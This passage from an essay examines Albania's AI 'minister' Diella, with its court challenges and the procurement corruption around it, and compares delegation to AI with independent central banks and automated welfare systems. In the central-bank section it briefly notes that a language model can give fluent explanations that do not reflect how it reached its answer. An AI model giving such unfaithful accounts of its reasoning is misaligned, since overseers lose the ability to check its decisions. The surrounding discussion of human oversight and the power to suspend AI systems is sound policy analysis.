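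The judges described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. In Radio Nacional's account, *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court added that using AI cannot transfer or replace public powers, and that the official who legally holds a power stays responsible for how AI exercises it. The court also said the state must ensure human oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

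Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the main question, because a minister has to be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility, according to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). Rama had taken a similar position two weeks before the ruling, when he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had not created Diella to transfer sovereignty to machines and that every public decision must have a human institution and a name behind it, as Zëri reported in *Rama* (2026).

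The ruling makes it harder to formally hand over decisions to Diella, but it may not stop officials from signing whichever bid it ranks first. To prevent this, someone would have to check how often officials depart from the ranking and whether they could defend the choices they sign.

In a separate case, the actor Anila Bisha is suing over the use of her likeness for Diella's avatar. She had agreed that the state could use it for the e-Albania assistant, but says she never agreed to play a minister. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) describes her lawsuit, in which she is seeking €1 million. Ta Nea reported that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case continue. Her case has so far got further than the other challenge, and no court has ruled on whether a machine may be called a minister.

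### Who runs the system that can't take bribes

Prosecutors suspect leaders of the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which developed Diella, of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group, and say that some bribes were delivered as cash in wine boxes, according to the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. A court ordered the agency's former director to report regularly to prosecutors, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*. No court has convicted anyone, and the suspect tenders do not include Diella's development.

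The OCCRP also reports that men with a police siren seized a technology entrepreneur in August 2025. He said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect the group that benefited from the tenders organised the abduction.

Even an honest ranking of bids would not have protected him. Corruption can start before the software ranks anything, when officials write a tender that only one company can win, or when threats keep rivals from bidding. Rama is right that software doesn't have cousins, but the people who choose its data and instructions do, and they can be corrupt too. An independent prosecutor's office, journalists and a competitor who was willing to complain have been effective against corruption here.

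Rama could still take Diella's role away quickly, because ministries award the contracts and the decrees make him responsible for the system. This would be harder if the ministries let Diella award the contracts and dismissed their purchasing staff.

### Why central banks are a tempting comparison

In many democracies, experts whom voters can't remove already set interest rates at an independent central bank. The usual reason resembles Rama's. A government that controls rates may cut them before an election to create a brief boom, even though inflation will follow. Because businesses and workers expect this, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without much of a boom. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) set out the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. The remedy is to give the decision to someone who doesn't face the same temptation.

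There is some evidence that delegation works. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993) that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. This is a correlation, and countries whose voters dislike inflation may be more likely to choose both independent central banks and low inflation.

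The delegation can also be reversed. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee of nine chooses the interest rate. The Bank of England publishes the committee's votes and reasons, and if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. In an extreme economic emergency the Treasury can take over the decision for a limited time, subject to Parliament's approval. Legislators can also change the mandate, as New Zealand's parliament did when it added an employment goal to its central bank's price stability goal in 2018 and removed it in 2023. The European Central Bank's mandate is harder to change because it is in a treaty that every member state would have to agree to amend.

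Under an arrangement like this, a parliament could set an AI system's goal, require published reasons for its decisions, let officials suspend it, and make its authority expire unless MPs renewed it. The health ministry could ask for all of these conditions in its contract.

But a central bank's independence works partly because its job is narrow. It mainly controls one number, and everyone can see the inflation rate a few months later. The ministry's system would weigh deaths against schooling, and nobody would see what a different plan would have done. A committee's reasons are also more informative than a language model's. Economists can question the committee's members, compare what they say with how they voted, and notice when they change their minds. A language model can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer.

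The biggest difference is how much expertise remains outside the institution. Universities, banks and finance ministries employ many economists who could set interest rates tolerably well at short notice. They can tell when the central bank has made a mistake, and a government that took back the decision could hire them. If AI replaced epidemiologists everywhere, the minister might still have the legal power to take back the epidemic response, but there would be no experts left to run it.

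Turkey shows how much written rules depend on the institutions around them. The law delegated interest rate decisions to the central bank, but the president could easily reverse that in practice, and nobody could stop him from doing it badly. He dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021 while pressing for lower rates, and annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

### Whether weak institutions delegated sooner

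These cases give little support to the claim that weak institutions delegate sooner. Australia and the Netherlands, which have some of the most capable governments in the world, automated early and on a large scale, which they could do because they had complete digital records of people's income and benefits. Albanian officials gave institutional weakness as their main reason for delegating, but Albania has so far delegated almost nothing beyond help with paperwork. This is consistent with governments needing a fair amount of capacity before they can delegate much.

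Most of the cases do involve weakness in a looser sense, since officials said they had too few staff, too little time or too much dishonesty to do the job by hand. But officials who want to save money or look modern may also give such reasons. Some other agencies with the same problems presumably hired more people instead, and without knowing how many did, nobody can say whether weakness made delegation more likely.

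There is stronger evidence that correcting errors takes working institutions. The agencies in Australia and the Netherlands stopped only after outsiders obtained documents, brought cases and forced ministers to answer, which required courts and parliaments that could make the government comply. Even then it took years, and the Dutch courts were part of the problem for most of that time. Robodebt might still be running in a country where judges obey the government or reporters fear arrest.

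That conclusion rests on a biased sample. Scandals become known because somebody exposed them, so the famous cases will always involve journalists and judges. Such a list leaves out errors that an agency quietly fixed and those that nobody has found. It also leaves out most of the systems that work, because benefits that arrive on time don't make the news.

None of the cases concerns a global problem, where an AI system's mistakes could be harder to prove and challenge. An Australian with a false debt could use her payslips to show that the machine was wrong. Someone who lost her job because of an AI system's epidemic order or climate policy would have no such proof, because she couldn't know what would have happened under a different decision. If the system served many countries, she might also have no court to hear her case.
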